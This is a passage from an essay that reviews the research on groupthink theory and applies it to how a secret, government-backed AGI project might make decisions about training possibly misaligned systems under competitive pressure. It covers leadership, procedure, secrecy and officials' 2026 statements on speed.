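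Longley and Pruitt also objected that Janis treated the push for agreement as always bad. *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations* (Choi and Kim, 1999) reports their argument that agreement does harm only when it comes before the group has considered its main options. Every group that decides anything has to agree at some point. So if the leaders of an AGI project all thought a system was safe, an outsider would learn little from their agreement without knowing when they reached it and what evidence they had looked at by then.

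Aldag, writing for the British Psychological Society, lists four meanings of groupthink that he and Fuller had identified more than twenty years earlier. In the loosest sense, groupthink just means relying too much on agreement. Psychologists knew about that long before Janis. In 1932 Richard Schanck described "pluralistic ignorance", in which each person who disagrees believes he is the only one and keeps quiet. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s showed how strongly people feel pressure to conform, even when the facts are obvious.

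Janis had a more demanding meaning in mind, a complete sequence from conditions through symptoms to defects. In 1989 he wrote that a few of the symptoms were not enough and that practically all of them should be present, along with the conditions and the defects. Other writers use the word for a cluster of bad habits that close-knit groups develop. In the fourth use, groupthink is whatever a group did before a bad decision, which makes it true by definition that groupthink leads to bad decisions.

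A forecast about AGI could use any of these meanings. It is reasonable to worry that the leaders of a secret project may agree too readily, and that worry doesn't depend on Janis's theory. The claim that the project will pass through his whole sequence is much stronger, and research on ordinary conformity doesn't support it.

The eight symptoms of groupthink may not be signs of one underlying problem. If they were, a group that scored high on one should tend to score high on the rest. Choi and Kim tested this with 108 employees in 30 teams at five large companies. Each team picked a crisis it had been through in the past year, and its members filled in questionnaires covering six of the eight symptoms. The six symptoms scored 0.25 on a standard measure of consistency, which normally runs from 0 to 1 and on which researchers look for at least 0.7.

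The answers fell into two sets. The first, made up of pressure on dissenters, rationalisation and self-censorship, rose with defective decision-making, as Janis would expect (a correlation of 0.44). The second, made up of belief in the group's morality and the illusions of unanimity and invulnerability, rose with the teams' own reports of success in handling their crises (a correlation of 0.47).

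Choi and Kim had not predicted this split and called it tentative. The second set still had a consistency of only 0.45. The teams also rated their own success, which may favour confident people, though Choi and Kim tried to limit this problem by taking the two ratings from different members of each team. Even so, the result makes it hard to justify adding up symptoms, because some of them may be signs that a team is working well.

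Esser reports similar trouble with a commercial questionnaire, the Groupthink Index, that one researcher gave to 284 people in 1994. Its consistency was 0.70 for the whole scale but ranged from 0.02 to 0.46 for individual symptoms. Esser thought the symptoms might not be distinct, or the questionnaire might be at fault. It asks members to judge the whole group, but they cannot see whether their colleagues are censoring themselves.

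### Few tests, and none of the whole chain

*Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of the theory, about one a year. It appeared in an anniversary special issue of *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*, which Turner and Pratkanis edited. They attributed the shortage partly to the theory itself, because it has many variables and Janis did not specify how to measure them. Experiments on groups are also expensive, since four participants supply only one group decision to analyse.

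A full test would have to create the conditions Janis described and then confirm every later link in his chain, ending with worse decisions. In 1993 Aldag and Fuller knew of no study that had done this, and of none whose results all agreed with the model. Five years later Turner and Pratkanis found no research that supported the whole sequence. Experimenters had usually tested only one or two links. Some got groups to discuss less, but few of those groups then made worse decisions, which Turner and Pratkanis regard as the hallmark of groupthink.

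The last link, from decision defects to bad outcomes, has some support. Herek, Janis and Huth scored 19 international crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973, and Esser reports that the crises with more decision defects tended to turn out worse for the United States. But Choi and Kim found no significant relation between defects and results in the company teams they studied. Philip Tetlock and his colleagues examined ten political decisions and found that two military rescue missions ended in embarrassment after fairly careful deliberation.

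Park (2000) made the most ambitious attempt at a full test in *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables*, setting out to measure all 24 variables in the model. According to Rose, Park put 256 students into 64 groups of four for a 50-minute role-playing exercise. The groups had formed only for the experiment, and their decisions had no real consequences. Park videotaped the discussions, coded what the students said and compared the results with 23 predictions drawn from Janis.

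Two of the 23 predictions held up. Aldag adds that another seven relationships were statistically significant but ran in the opposite direction to Janis's prediction, which leaves 14 with no clear effect. Park concluded that Janis was "only partially correct", which Aldag thinks is far too kind. Two is little more than chance would produce. If none of the 23 links existed, a researcher using the usual 5 per cent threshold would still expect about one significant result. The seven reversals are harder to put down to chance. They suggest that Park's measures detected something about how the groups worked, and that it was often the opposite of what Janis described.

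Later work has done little to change this. By Rose's count in 2011, only three of the 24 variables had been tested a good number of times. In an undergraduate thesis, *Why Empirical Studies of the Groupthink Model have Failed*, Rajakumar (2019) still contrasts case studies, which mostly support the model, with experiments, which support it partially at best and differ on which parts they support. Aldag wrote in 2022 that the shortage of research had, if anything, become more apparent. He suspects that the theory's fame discourages new work because supportive findings seem unremarkable and contrary ones heretical.

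Fuller and Aldag's *Organizational Tonypandy* (1998) was the harshest article in the anniversary issue. "Tonypandy" is a term from Josephine Tey's detective novel *The Daughter of Time* for a false story that people who know better leave uncorrected. Fuller and Aldag said they were playing devil's advocate, but Aldag makes much the same argument in the 2022 article without that disclaimer. He borrows the comedian Stephen Colbert's word "truthiness", for claims that feel true whatever the evidence. Groupthink has vivid stories and a sinister name, and most people can remember a meeting that fits, which explains why the theory spread without much evidence. This appeal does not show that the theory is false, so the case against it has to rest on the tests.

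### Three ways to read the list

A reader who accepts Janis's conditions still has to decide how they combine. Turner and Pratkanis distinguish three readings, each with different implications for an AGI project.

On the strict reading, groupthink occurs only when all the conditions are present. A project that avoided even one of them would be safe from groupthink, though not from other kinds of error. Kokotajlo's argument about secret AGI includes nothing like low self-esteem, which is one of the conditions, so on this reading it gives no reason to expect groupthink. But the strict reading does not fit Janis's favourite example, since he found no low self-esteem in the Watergate group.

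On the additive reading, groupthink grows more pronounced as a group meets more of the conditions. Counting the conditions is informative only on this reading, which is also the one most people have in mind when they say that a secret project racing China would meet nearly all of them. Turner and Pratkanis knew of no published evidence for this reading or the strict one.

They thought the evidence better fitted a particularistic reading, in which the result depends on which conditions occur together and on the situation they create. Two conditions might do harm only in combination, or one might cancel another. Almost any result is compatible with this reading, so it is hard to refute and gives a forecaster little help. Nobody has studied a group with the particular combination of conditions that an AGI project would have.

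Turner, Pratkanis and two colleagues had run into this problem themselves in 1992, in an experiment with 60 groups of three students that Rajakumar describes. They gave some groups a shared identity, with name tags and a talk about what the members had in common. They put some groups under threat by telling them that the researchers would film their discussion and use the film in training if the group did badly. The groups with both the identity and the threat, and the groups with neither, made the worst decisions. On the additive reading, the groups with neither should have decided best.

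The psychologist Clark McCauley provided the best material for checking the additive reading against real decisions. In 1989 he reread Janis's descriptions of the original seven cases and recorded which conditions each group had met. He treated the Cuban missile crisis as two decisions. Kennedy's advisers first settled quickly on a tough military response, which McCauley classed as groupthink. They then argued carefully about what form it should take and chose a naval blockade, which is Janis's example of a vigilant decision. Esser, who tabulates the results, notes that McCauley used eight conditions instead of Janis's seven.

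| Decision | Type | Conditions met, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Watergate cover-up | Groupthink | 8 |
| Escalation in Vietnam | Groupthink | 6 |
| Missile crisis, choice of a military response | Groupthink | 6 |
| Bay of Pigs | Groupthink | 5 |
| Advance into North Korea | Groupthink | 5 |
| Missile crisis, choice of the blockade | Vigilant | 5 |
| Marshall Plan | Vigilant | 4 |
| Pearl Harbor | Groupthink | 3 |

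The six groupthink decisions met 5.5 conditions on average and the two vigilant ones met 4.5. The additive reading requires a difference in this direction, but the difference is small, and excluding Watergate halves it by lowering the groupthink average to 5.0. Pearl Harbor met fewer conditions than either vigilant decision, and the Bay of Pigs met exactly as many as the blockade.

If the count were used as a test for groupthink, the best cut-off, five or more, would classify six of the eight decisions correctly. Classifying all eight as groupthink would also get six right.

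All eight groups were cohesive and faced an external threat, so those conditions cannot distinguish the groupthink cases from the vigilant ones. Aldag and Fuller leave them out and compare the decisions on the remaining six conditions. The groupthink cases met 21 of a possible 36, and the vigilant cases met 5 of 12. Without Watergate, the groupthink cases met 15 of 30.

Eight decisions are too few to settle the question, and the sample favours Janis because McCauley relied on the descriptions in Janis's book. The most telling comparison is between the two halves of the missile crisis. McCauley saw groupthink in one decision and careful argument in the other, although the group was the same and the count of conditions differed by one. If he was right, a group can move in and out of groupthink while most of the conditions stay the same.

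The jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking is harder to reconcile with the additive reading. Neck and Moorhead (1992) found five of Janis's seven conditions; the exceptions were that the jury had no directive leader and worked methodically. That is a higher proportion than McCauley found for the Bay of Pigs, although the two lists differ. Yet Neck and Moorhead saw none of the eight symptoms or seven defects, and they credited this to the jury's methodical procedures.

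If the conditions are additive, a group with five of the seven should show at least some groupthink. The strict reading fits the case because two conditions were missing, and the particularistic reading fits easily because those two may matter most. But Neck and Moorhead used the same narrative method as Janis, so their verdict has a similar weakness. Researchers who have decided that a group worked well may overlook signs of trouble, just as researchers who know about a fiasco may see trouble everywhere.

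### What the theory's defenders reply

Esser, who reviewed much of the same evidence in 1998, thought it too early to say whether the theory was valid, needed changes or should be rejected. He thought its main value was heuristic, meaning that it had led researchers to new distinctions and testable ideas, such as McCauley's distinction between internalisation and compliance. A theory can be useful in this way and still be wrong, so its heuristic value does not help anyone estimate how likely an AGI project is to fail.

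Other defenders say the experiments never tested Janis's theory properly. He wrote about officials who faced war and disgrace alongside colleagues they valued. Experimenters tried to produce cohesion by telling students their personalities matched, and set them tasks such as ranking the items left after a fire at sea. Esser considered ranking tasks less than ideal because the students only had to choose from a list of options. The first defect Janis named in group decisions is failing to look for other options, and a group that is given all the options cannot show it. The choice of task also affected results. In a 1984 study by Callaway and Esser, the fire-at-sea exercise gave the theory some support, but a horse-trading puzzle with one correct answer gave it none.

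This is a fair objection, and it applies to Park's students as well. But some researchers used more realistic groups, and their results still did not match Janis's predictions. Moorhead and Montanari, who had complained that earlier experiments failed to create the right conditions, studied 45 student teams that had worked together for three months in a competitive business simulation. Some of the links they found supported Janis, but several were the opposite of what he predicted. Choi and Kim studied teams that had been through real crises at work, and half of the groupthink symptoms they measured were associated with success.

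Turner and Pratkanis call the resulting impasse a "disconfirmation dilemma". When a study fails to produce groupthink, nobody can tell whether the theory is wrong or the study was poor. Turner and Pratkanis kept the theory but proposed that groupthink is a group's effort to protect a flattering shared picture of itself, which they thought would explain some of the odd results.

If laboratory groups are poor stand-ins because no laboratory can reproduce the secrecy, danger and loyalty that Janis had in mind, the failed experiments are weak evidence against his theory, but the few successful ones are also weak evidence for it. Case studies would then be the main support for a forecast about AGI, and researchers chose most of those cases because they already looked like failures.

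Aldag still allows that Janis's advice may help a group that faces a decision under very high stress and has not been together long enough to learn how to disagree. A new AGI project could well be such a group if it had to decide whether to keep training a system it only partly understood while a rival was close behind.

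## The case that leadership and procedure decide the outcome

The DeLorean jury and, in the second half of the missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers argued carefully even though they met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink. Several researchers who compared political decisions more systematically came to think Janis was right that the leader's conduct and the group's procedure matter a great deal, but they think closeness among members and outside danger matter little.

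Applied to AGI, this view falls between the two described so far. A single project could fail in the way Janis feared, but its designers would have some control over whether it did. Although they could not control how close China is, they could choose who chairs the decision group and what the group must do before it decides.

### Kennedy's advisers in October 1962

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy heard about them on the 16th and called together a group of advisers that became known as the Executive Committee, or ExComm. Its members included Rusk, McNamara, Dillon, Bundy and Robert Kennedy, who had all advised the president on the Bay of Pigs eighteen months earlier. They considered bombing the sites, invading the island and blockading it. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and on the 28th the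 Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

Janis attributed the better performance to the way the group worked. Kennedy wanted his advisers to question the whole problem, not just speak for their own departments. He invited outside specialists and let the group cross-examine them. He also stayed away from several early sessions, partly so that his advisers would speak more freely and partly because cancelling his engagements would have attracted attention.

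The advisers split into subgroups as well. As Robert Kennedy later told it, some wrote the case for an air strike and others the case for a blockade, each group including a draft of the president's speech and plans for what might go wrong. The two sides then exchanged papers, criticised each other's and rewrote their own. Before the Bay of Pigs, by contrast, the CIA officials who wanted the landing were also the ones who answered doubts about it.

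The comparison between the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 is the best argument for this position. Kennedy was president both times, with many of the same advisers, and the danger in 1962 was far greater, so neither closeness nor threat can explain why the group did better. But procedure wasn't the only difference. By 1962 the advisers knew one another and the government much better, and none of them wanted to repeat the public humiliation of the landing. They had also inherited the landing plan from Eisenhower's administration, whereas in 1962 they worked out the options themselves.

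McCauley's reading gives the procedures less credit, because he classed the advisers' quick first choice of a military response as groupthink. Esser reports that McCauley attributed it to internalisation, so there might have been no hidden doubts for a better meeting to draw out. On this view, the subgroups and outside specialists worked only on what kind of force to use. An AGI project could easily make the same mistake if its decision group carefully debated which tests to run before the next stage of training but never seriously considered whether to go ahead.

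Kennedy also made one of the most important decisions outside ExComm. On 27 October he met a few of its members separately and had his brother tell the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within months. He kept this from the rest of the group. The promise probably helped end the crisis, so the procedures that Janis admired cannot have produced the whole result.

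### Tetlock's ten decisions

Philip Tetlock first tested Janis's account in 1979 by scoring the public statements of leaders in five of the cases. As Janis would expect, speakers in the groupthink cases described the issues in simpler terms and praised their own side more. Janis would also expect them to be harsher about their opponents, but they were not. Aldag and Fuller note that Tetlock attributed this mismatch to his method, since public statements may not show what leaders think of an enemy.

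*Assessing political group dynamics* (Tetlock, Peterson and three colleagues, 1992) is the most rigorous test of groupthink theory on real political decisions. It covers ten decisions: Janis's original seven and three more that he had named as likely cases of groupthink. The three were the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany in 1938 and 1939, President Ford's attempt to rescue the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodia had seized in 1975, and President Carter's attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran in 1980.

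They used a method called a Q sort. A coder receives a pack of cards, each with one statement about how a group works, and sorts them into piles that run from least to most typical of the group. Each pile takes only a fixed number of cards, so a coder who thinks a group was rushed, closed-minded and overbearing has to decide which description fits it best and cannot tick every item on Janis's list. *The Group Dynamics Q-Sort in Organizational Research* (Peterson, Owens and Martorana, 1999) later offered a 100-item version for general use.

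Tetlock's coders read books and articles about each decision and sorted the cards as each writer would have sorted them. The researchers also prepared "ideal" sorts for a perfect case of groupthink, for other kinds of bad decision-making and for several kinds of vigilant decision-making. They then measured how closely the sorts for each real case matched each ideal.

The results agreed with Janis on all seven of his cases. Five resembled the groupthink ideal, with Watergate the best example, as Janis had thought. The Marshall Plan and the missile crisis resembled the vigilant ideal. Among the three new cases, appeasement fitted groupthink, but the *Mayaguez* and Iran rescue missions did not. Choi and Kim quote Tetlock's team as writing that the officials in both rescues showed "many more symptoms of vigilance than of groupthink". Yet marines stormed an island where the Cambodians weren't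 holding the *Mayaguez* crew, and the Iran mission failed in the desert after several helicopters broke down.

In 1984, another researcher found all eight symptoms of groupthink in the Iran decision. Esser trusts the Q sort more because the earlier analysis was fairly casual. Even so, the disagreement shows that two readers of the same meetings can classify them in opposite ways.

Finally, Tetlock's team built a causal model using LISREL, a statistical method that estimates a set of supposed causal links together. According to Esser, the links were strong from structural and procedural faults to concurrence-seeking, from concurrence-seeking to the symptoms, and from the symptoms to the decision defects. Cohesion and the "provocative situational context" (external threat and low self-esteem) had only weak links to concurrence-seeking, and Tetlock's team suggested a simpler model that leaves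 both out.

Ten decisions are very few for estimating so many links. Having several accounts of each adds less than it might, because historians of the same event draw on the same memoirs and documents. The historians also knew how the decisions had turned out, and those who wrote after 1972 may have read Janis. The match with his classification therefore shows that he represented the published histories fairly, not that the histories were right. Because each sort described both the leader and the group's behaviour, a historian who disliked Nixon could have made the two look more closely connected than they were.

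The weak result for cohesion and threat is also limited because, by McCauley's tally, neither condition varied among Janis's original cases. The study therefore gives little reason to think that a threatened group decides as well as an unthreatened one. It does show that groups under threat can differ a great deal, and that these differences are associated with leadership and organisation.

Experiments on procedure support the theory only modestly. Of the four that Esser found, three gave it some support and one found no effect. In one of the three, researchers told student groups that time was short and cooperation necessary, and the groups whose members also believed they were compatible disagreed least. In another, groups that had to be unanimous made poorer decisions than groups that could decide by majority. Experiments on directive leaders have been more consistent.

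### From a good procedure to a good result

In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) examined 19 presidential crises to test whether careful procedure leads to better results. Outside experts rated how each crisis had turned out for the vital interests of the United States and for the level of international conflict. Crises with more defects in the decision process tended to end worse on both counts.

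Using outside experts improved on Janis's own books, but it did not remove hindsight bias, because the people who wrote the histories still knew how events had turned out. Failures also leave better records of bad meetings, because a president's humiliation leads to inquiries and resentful memoirs, while few people investigate a success to find out which warnings went unread.

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, criticized the study's treatment of the missile crisis, the best documented of its 19 cases. He argued that Herek, Janis and Huth had relied on sources that newer evidence showed to be incomplete, and he questioned both their conclusions and their criteria for a good process. They replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Herek, Janis and Huth 1989). One disputed case cannot overturn a pattern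 across 19, but it's worrying that the dispute concerns the best documented one, because the scores for less famous crises rest on thinner sources.

Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of Groupthink*, re-examined the same 19 crises to find the sources of the defects. They identified five factors: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedures, overestimation of the group, closed-mindedness and pressures towards uniformity. The last three are Janis's own headings for the symptoms of groupthink, so it is unsurprising that they accompany bad decisions. Of his seven conditions, only directive leadership and the lack of methodical procedure are on the list. Similarity among the members and a recent failure showed no link with faulty decisions.

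In a second study, *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) examined 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, all later than the cases Janis had used to build his model. They coded each decision with set definitions, surveyed 21 foreign-policy experts about the results, and used regression to look for links. The group's structure and the way it handled information were both linked to how well decisions turned out for national interests and international conflict. Situational factors such as stress mattered very little, either for the results or for how well the group handled information.

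This is better evidence for the middle position than the missile crisis, because the cases were new and there were more of them. But it cannot show that the procedure produced the result. A capable president may both run good meetings and choose good policies, and the policies might have been as good without the meetings.

The evidence from companies is more mixed. In *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams*, Peterson, Owens and colleagues (1998) applied the Q sort to the top managers of seven Fortune 500 companies, comparing a time when each team was succeeding with a time when it was failing. Comparing each company with itself removes many of the differences between firms. The failing teams looked more like groupthink and the successful ones more like vigilance, but ideal sorts based on other theories matched success and failure better than Janis's did. Some successful teams took risks,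 were cohesive and had strong, opinionated leaders, and some failing teams debated so much that they split into factions.

Choi and Kim's study of company teams suggests another limit. Janis's model ends when the group has decided, but a team also has to carry out its decision. In their data, teams that kept up more outside contacts and drew more on outside resources reported much better results (a correlation of 0.56), while decision defects had no clear link to results. In the Iran mission, too, a careful choice in Washington could not keep the helicopters working.

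### What follows for a single AGI project

These studies agree on less than their titles suggest, as the conditions they support show.

| Study | Decisions | Conditions linked to groupthink or poor decisions | Conditions with little or no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCauley | Janis's seven cases, counted as eight decisions | Directive leadership, insulation, similarity among members | Cohesion, external threat |
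| Tetlock and Peterson | Ten | Faults of structure and procedure, taken together | Cohesion, external threat and low self-esteem |
| Schafer and Crichlow, 1996 | 19 crises | Directive leadership, no methodical procedure | Similarity among members, recent failure |
| Schafer and Crichlow, 2002 | 31 | Structure of the group | The situation |

Leadership has the broadest support. Procedure comes next, although McCauley did not count it among the best predictors. The two studies that looked separately at similarity among members reached different conclusions about its effect.

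This literature is not about AI, so applying it to an AGI project is an inference. Suppose two projects have the same secrecy, the same vetted staff and the same Chinese rival. In the first, the director opens the meeting by saying that she hopes to start the next training run on Monday, and the head of alignment reports to the person in charge of training. In the second, the director asks for everyone's written judgment before giving her own, and the group may not approve a run until it has answered every recorded objection. Tetlock's simpler model would predict groupthink in the first project and much less of it in the second. Counting conditions alone would make the projects look more alike than different, since they share insulation, threat and a similar staff.

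If leadership and procedure decide the outcome, the first things to ask about a single AGI project are who chairs its decision group, whether that person is also responsible for the schedule, and what happens to written objections. It would be a mistake to oppose the project on the assumption that groupthink is inevitable, or to defend it because its leaders are brilliant and get on well.

Secrecy is a harder problem for this position. Janis classed insulation as a structural fault, so it belongs to the block of conditions that did well in Tetlock's model, and McCauley named it as one of the best predictors. The research gives some reason to worry less about a rival, but hardly any to worry less about insulation. ExComm consulted outsiders while it met in secret, but it had to keep its secret for only about a week, whereas Kokotajlo expects AGI to stay secret for months.

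Good procedures may also not outlast the leader who chose them. Rusk, McNamara and Bundy all took part in the careful argument of October 1962. All three then advised Johnson on Vietnam, and Janis found groupthink there within two years of the missile crisis. The better way of working had not survived the change of president. Schafer and Crichlow wrote of *traditions* of impartial leadership and methodical procedure, which a new AGI project would not have. Even if its first director ran meetings well, a successor could stop doing so at any time unless prevented by a rule outside the director's control.

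Procedure also helps less when the leader does not want to know the answer. Aldag and Fuller point out that Janis's model assumes group members share a goal and want the best decision. A director who has promised the president a result by the spring could hold every required meeting and treat the objections as a formality. In Kramer's account, Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the potential political damage, which fits this worry better than it fits Janis's model.

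### When the result stays hidden

The studies of procedure and outcome all depended on visible outcomes. The Cuban exiles lost at the Bay of Pigs within three days, and the missile crisis was over in thirteen. Even Vietnam, which took years, produced results that experts could later rate. A decision to keep training a possibly misaligned system might have no visible result for a long time.

The missile crisis suggests a weakness in the case for procedure. Kennedy had reason to change his meetings because the Bay of Pigs invasion had failed publicly, and he had eighteen months to apply the lesson before a much more dangerous decision. An AGI project with a flawed procedure might never get such a warning. If its early systems seemed to work, its leaders would have no obvious reason to change anything, and the first clear evidence of a mistake could come from a system too capable to correct.

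The other problem is that a hidden failure counts as a success. In *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered*, Raven raises the "frightening possibility" that Nixon's group came close to getting away with Watergate. If the cover-up had held, nobody would have studied those meetings, and Janis would have lost his best example. An AGI project's clean record could similarly mislead it if its failures stayed hidden.

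Even the missile crisis looks less reassuring on this point than it did to Janis. ExComm did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, a fact American officials learned about thirty years later. If Kennedy had chosen an invasion, the landing force might have faced nuclear weapons that no subgroup had planned for. The group had a good procedure and reached a good result, but it lacked one of the most important facts. Careful deliberation can bring out what somebody knows and has not said, as it might have done with the doubts about the Bay of Pigs, but it cannot supply a test for alignment that nobody has invented.

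Kramer and Dougherty (2013), in *Groupthink as Communication Process, not Outcome*, treat groupthink as a matter of how people communicate, regardless of how the decision turns out. (This Kramer is a communication scholar, not the one who re-examined the Bay of Pigs.) Outsiders judging an AGI project would also have to focus on process, since its quality might be the only thing anyone could check. But the reason to care about process comes from crises whose outcomes were public, and applying it where outcomes are hidden assumes that the link between process and outcome still holds.

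Some parts of a good procedure are useful even then. A group can examine the risks of its favoured plan and prepare a fallback without knowing whether the plan will work. Kennedy could still order an air strike after the blockade, but he could not have undone an air strike. A decision group that could not tell whether its system was aligned could likewise choose the step that left it most able to change its mind, such as a three-month delay or a further run under tight restrictions. That would protect it only while the restrictions held and it kept looking for evidence that it had been wrong.

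## Would the project's leaders announce the answer first?

Directive leadership has more consistent support from experiments than any other condition on Janis's list. It is also the easiest to check in advance, because the people most likely to oversee an American AGI project have already said publicly what they want from AI. How worrying this is depends on what the experiments measured.

### Facts that nobody mentioned

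In a 1977 experiment by Flowers, teams of undergraduates played school administrators dealing with an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in class. Each student knew some facts that the others did not. Flowers had trained some team leaders to invite discussion and others to press for their own solution and a unanimous decision. Teams whose leaders invited discussion used more of the facts and proposed more solutions. Whether the members were friends or strangers made no difference, and Flowers suggested that Janis's theory might have to drop cohesion as a critical variable.

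Giving members different facts makes self-censorship easier to detect. As Esser points out, an observer can see which facts a member had but never mentioned.

Fodor and Smith used the same method in 1982, but they chose leaders by personality instead of training them. Groups whose leaders had scored high on need for power mentioned fewer facts and considered fewer proposals. To draw members together, they promised some groups a reward for the best performance, but this had no effect.

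In 1985 Leana gave teams of college students details of six employees and asked in what order a company should lay them off. Some leaders stated their preferred answer early, and others encouraged everyone to take part. Teams whose leaders stated a preference early proposed and discussed fewer solutions and tended to adopt the leader's. But Esser's summary lists no effect of leadership on how many facts came up or how often members discussed risks. This matters for an AGI project because failing to examine the risks of the favoured plan would probably be the most damaging defect.

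The student teams in Moorhead and Montanari's business simulation chose their own leaders during the exercise. As Janis would expect, teams whose leaders promoted a solution discouraged dissent more and were more convinced of their own morality, but contrary to his theory, they also considered more alternatives. Because nobody assigned the leaders, the cause may run the other way, and teams that already agreed may have made it easy for someone to take charge.

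For a master's thesis in 1994, Noni Richardson trained one member of each group to lead in a directive or non-directive style. Groups with directive leaders showed more symptoms of groupthink, including self-censorship and mindguarding, mentioned fewer facts, and decided faster. *Testing the groupthink model* (Richardson Ahlfinger and Esser, 2001) describes an experiment with the same design and matching results. It is very probably the published version of the thesis, so the two should count as one study. Richardson Ahlfinger and Esser also tested whether groups of people predisposed to conform were more prone to groupthink, and found no support for this.

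| Experiment | Effect of directive leaders on the discussion | Effect on the quality of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, 1977 | Fewer facts and solutions | No measure |
| Fodor and Smith, 1982 | Fewer facts and proposals | No measure |
| Leana, 1985 | Fewer solutions | No measure |
| Moorhead and Montanari, 1986 | Less dissent, but more alternatives | None found |
| Richardson, 1994 (published 2001) | Fewer facts, more symptoms, faster decisions | None found |

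### Less discussion, but not clearly worse decisions

None of these five experiments showed that a directive leader made a group decide worse. Three did not score the decisions, and the other two found no difference in their quality. The experiments support only the first part of Janis's claim, that directive leaders narrow a discussion.

The evidence that directive leaders narrow a group's discussion is weaker than it looks. Aldag and Fuller object that if a leader promotes his own view and prevents others from exploring alternatives, the group will, almost by definition, explore few alternatives. When Flowers trained leaders to press for their own solution and their teams proposed fewer solutions, the result partly confirmed that the leaders had followed their training. Fodor and Smith's experiment is less open to this objection because they selected leaders by their need for power, which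 does not by definition stop other people from mentioning facts.

Aldag and Fuller also complained in 1993 that experimenters had studied only students with hypothetical or simulated problems. They overlooked one exception, Kyle's 1980 University of British Columbia thesis, *Groupthink in decision making*. Kyle put 192 government and corporate staff in groups of four to propose policies on immigration and capital punishment. Two observers rated recordings of the discussions, and specialists in immigration and law rated the proposals. The results did not support groupthink theory as a whole, but leadership style mattered most for the quality of the decision-making. If "quality of the decision-making" refers mainly to the discussions rather than the proposals, Kyle's result is closer to the student experiments than it first appears.

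*When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) reports three laboratory studies in which leaders who felt more powerful talked more, and their teams communicated less openly and performed worse. This happened only when the leader held an official position. Tost and her colleagues think team members will yield the floor to someone with a title but not to a talkative colleague without one. In 2025 Harvard revoked Gino's tenure after concluding that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies, so it would be wise to wait for a replication before relying heavily on this result.

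Laboratory experiments may also fail to show the harm a directive leader can do. A student leader's favourite answer was probably about as good as anyone else's, so a team lost little by adopting it. But the director of an AGI project who has promised the president a working system by spring would be biased towards meeting that deadline. If the group adopts the director's answer, it adopts that bias too, and its members are likely not to mention facts that favour waiting.

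Expert advice may limit the harm from directive leadership. Saylor Academy's *More on Groupthink* cites a 2004 finding by Smith that, when an expert was present, groups with directive leaders made better decisions than groups with non-directive ones. An AGI project would have plenty of experts, so a directive leader might do well if the alignment researchers were present and free to speak.

### Going along and being convinced

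Leana also compared her teams' decisions with what their members privately thought. Members of teams with directive leaders tended to adopt the leader's solution but expressed less private agreement with it. This is compliance, whereas Janis mostly had in mind internalisation, or real conversion. Courtright, who ran an early experiment on groupthink, also thought compliance explained more of groupthink than Janis allowed.

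McCauley reread Janis's cases and found compliance in two of the six groupthink decisions, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, and internalisation in the other four. He also suggested that compliance may be more likely when members come from different backgrounds. A merged project that brought together company executives, military officers and White House staff could be that kind of group.

During a meeting, a leader can't tell compliance from real agreement, because everyone says yes in both cases. Only a secret ballot would show the difference. Compliance is less dangerous in an AGI project, because someone still has doubts and might tell an auditor or successor. But the students in Leana's experiment worked on one short task. People who spend months defending a decision to colleagues may well come to believe in it, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether that happens.

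Paul 't Hart found a form of compliance that does not require the leader to say much. He studied the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, in which President Reagan's staff secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted some of the proceeds to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. According to Esser, 't Hart found all eight symptoms of groupthink there but argued that team spirit was unnecessary. The members had strong ties to Reagan and did what they thought he wanted, which 't Hart called "anticipatory compliance." Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, later testified that he had approved the diversion without telling the president because he was sure Reagan would have agreed.

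'T Hart's analysis has the weakness common to case studies that start from a scandal, and he used the case to illustrate his own revision of the theory. But it suggests that asking the leader to keep quiet in meetings may not solve the problem. Kennedy could stay away from some of his advisers' sessions during the missile crisis, but if a president has spent a year telling the country that America must win, his staff will know his view even when he is absent.

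### What officials have said about speed

Such public statements are already easy to find. President Trump said on 4 October 2026 that his Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy on AI, would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence," according to Financial Express. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its head, Jay Clayton, had told the *Wall Street Journal* the day before that Trump insisted on American primacy and that "the risk of not being first is high."

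Clayton's reasoning matters more than the slogan. *Trump names national intelligence chief* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports his argument that falling behind would increase known and unknown risks, especially from adversaries, and that being first would help the government deal with them. On this view, speed is a safety measure. An alignment researcher asking for a three-month delay would then have to show that the system is more dangerous than the delay, to a chair who has said that falling behind is dangerous.

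Trump has argued that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage and that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI. Cybernews reports that on 29 September he said he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing the technology. Their November agreement on military AI did not change the competition between their countries. The companies' December timetable for carrying out the White House accord includes no promise to slow down.

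Neither Clayton nor Trump has a technical background in AI, so both would rely on what others told them about a system's alignment. Trump's outside advisers on AI include the venture capitalist David Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose company would probably sell fewer chips in a slowdown. A president can get balanced advice from people with a stake in the outcome, but only if someone makes the opposing case.

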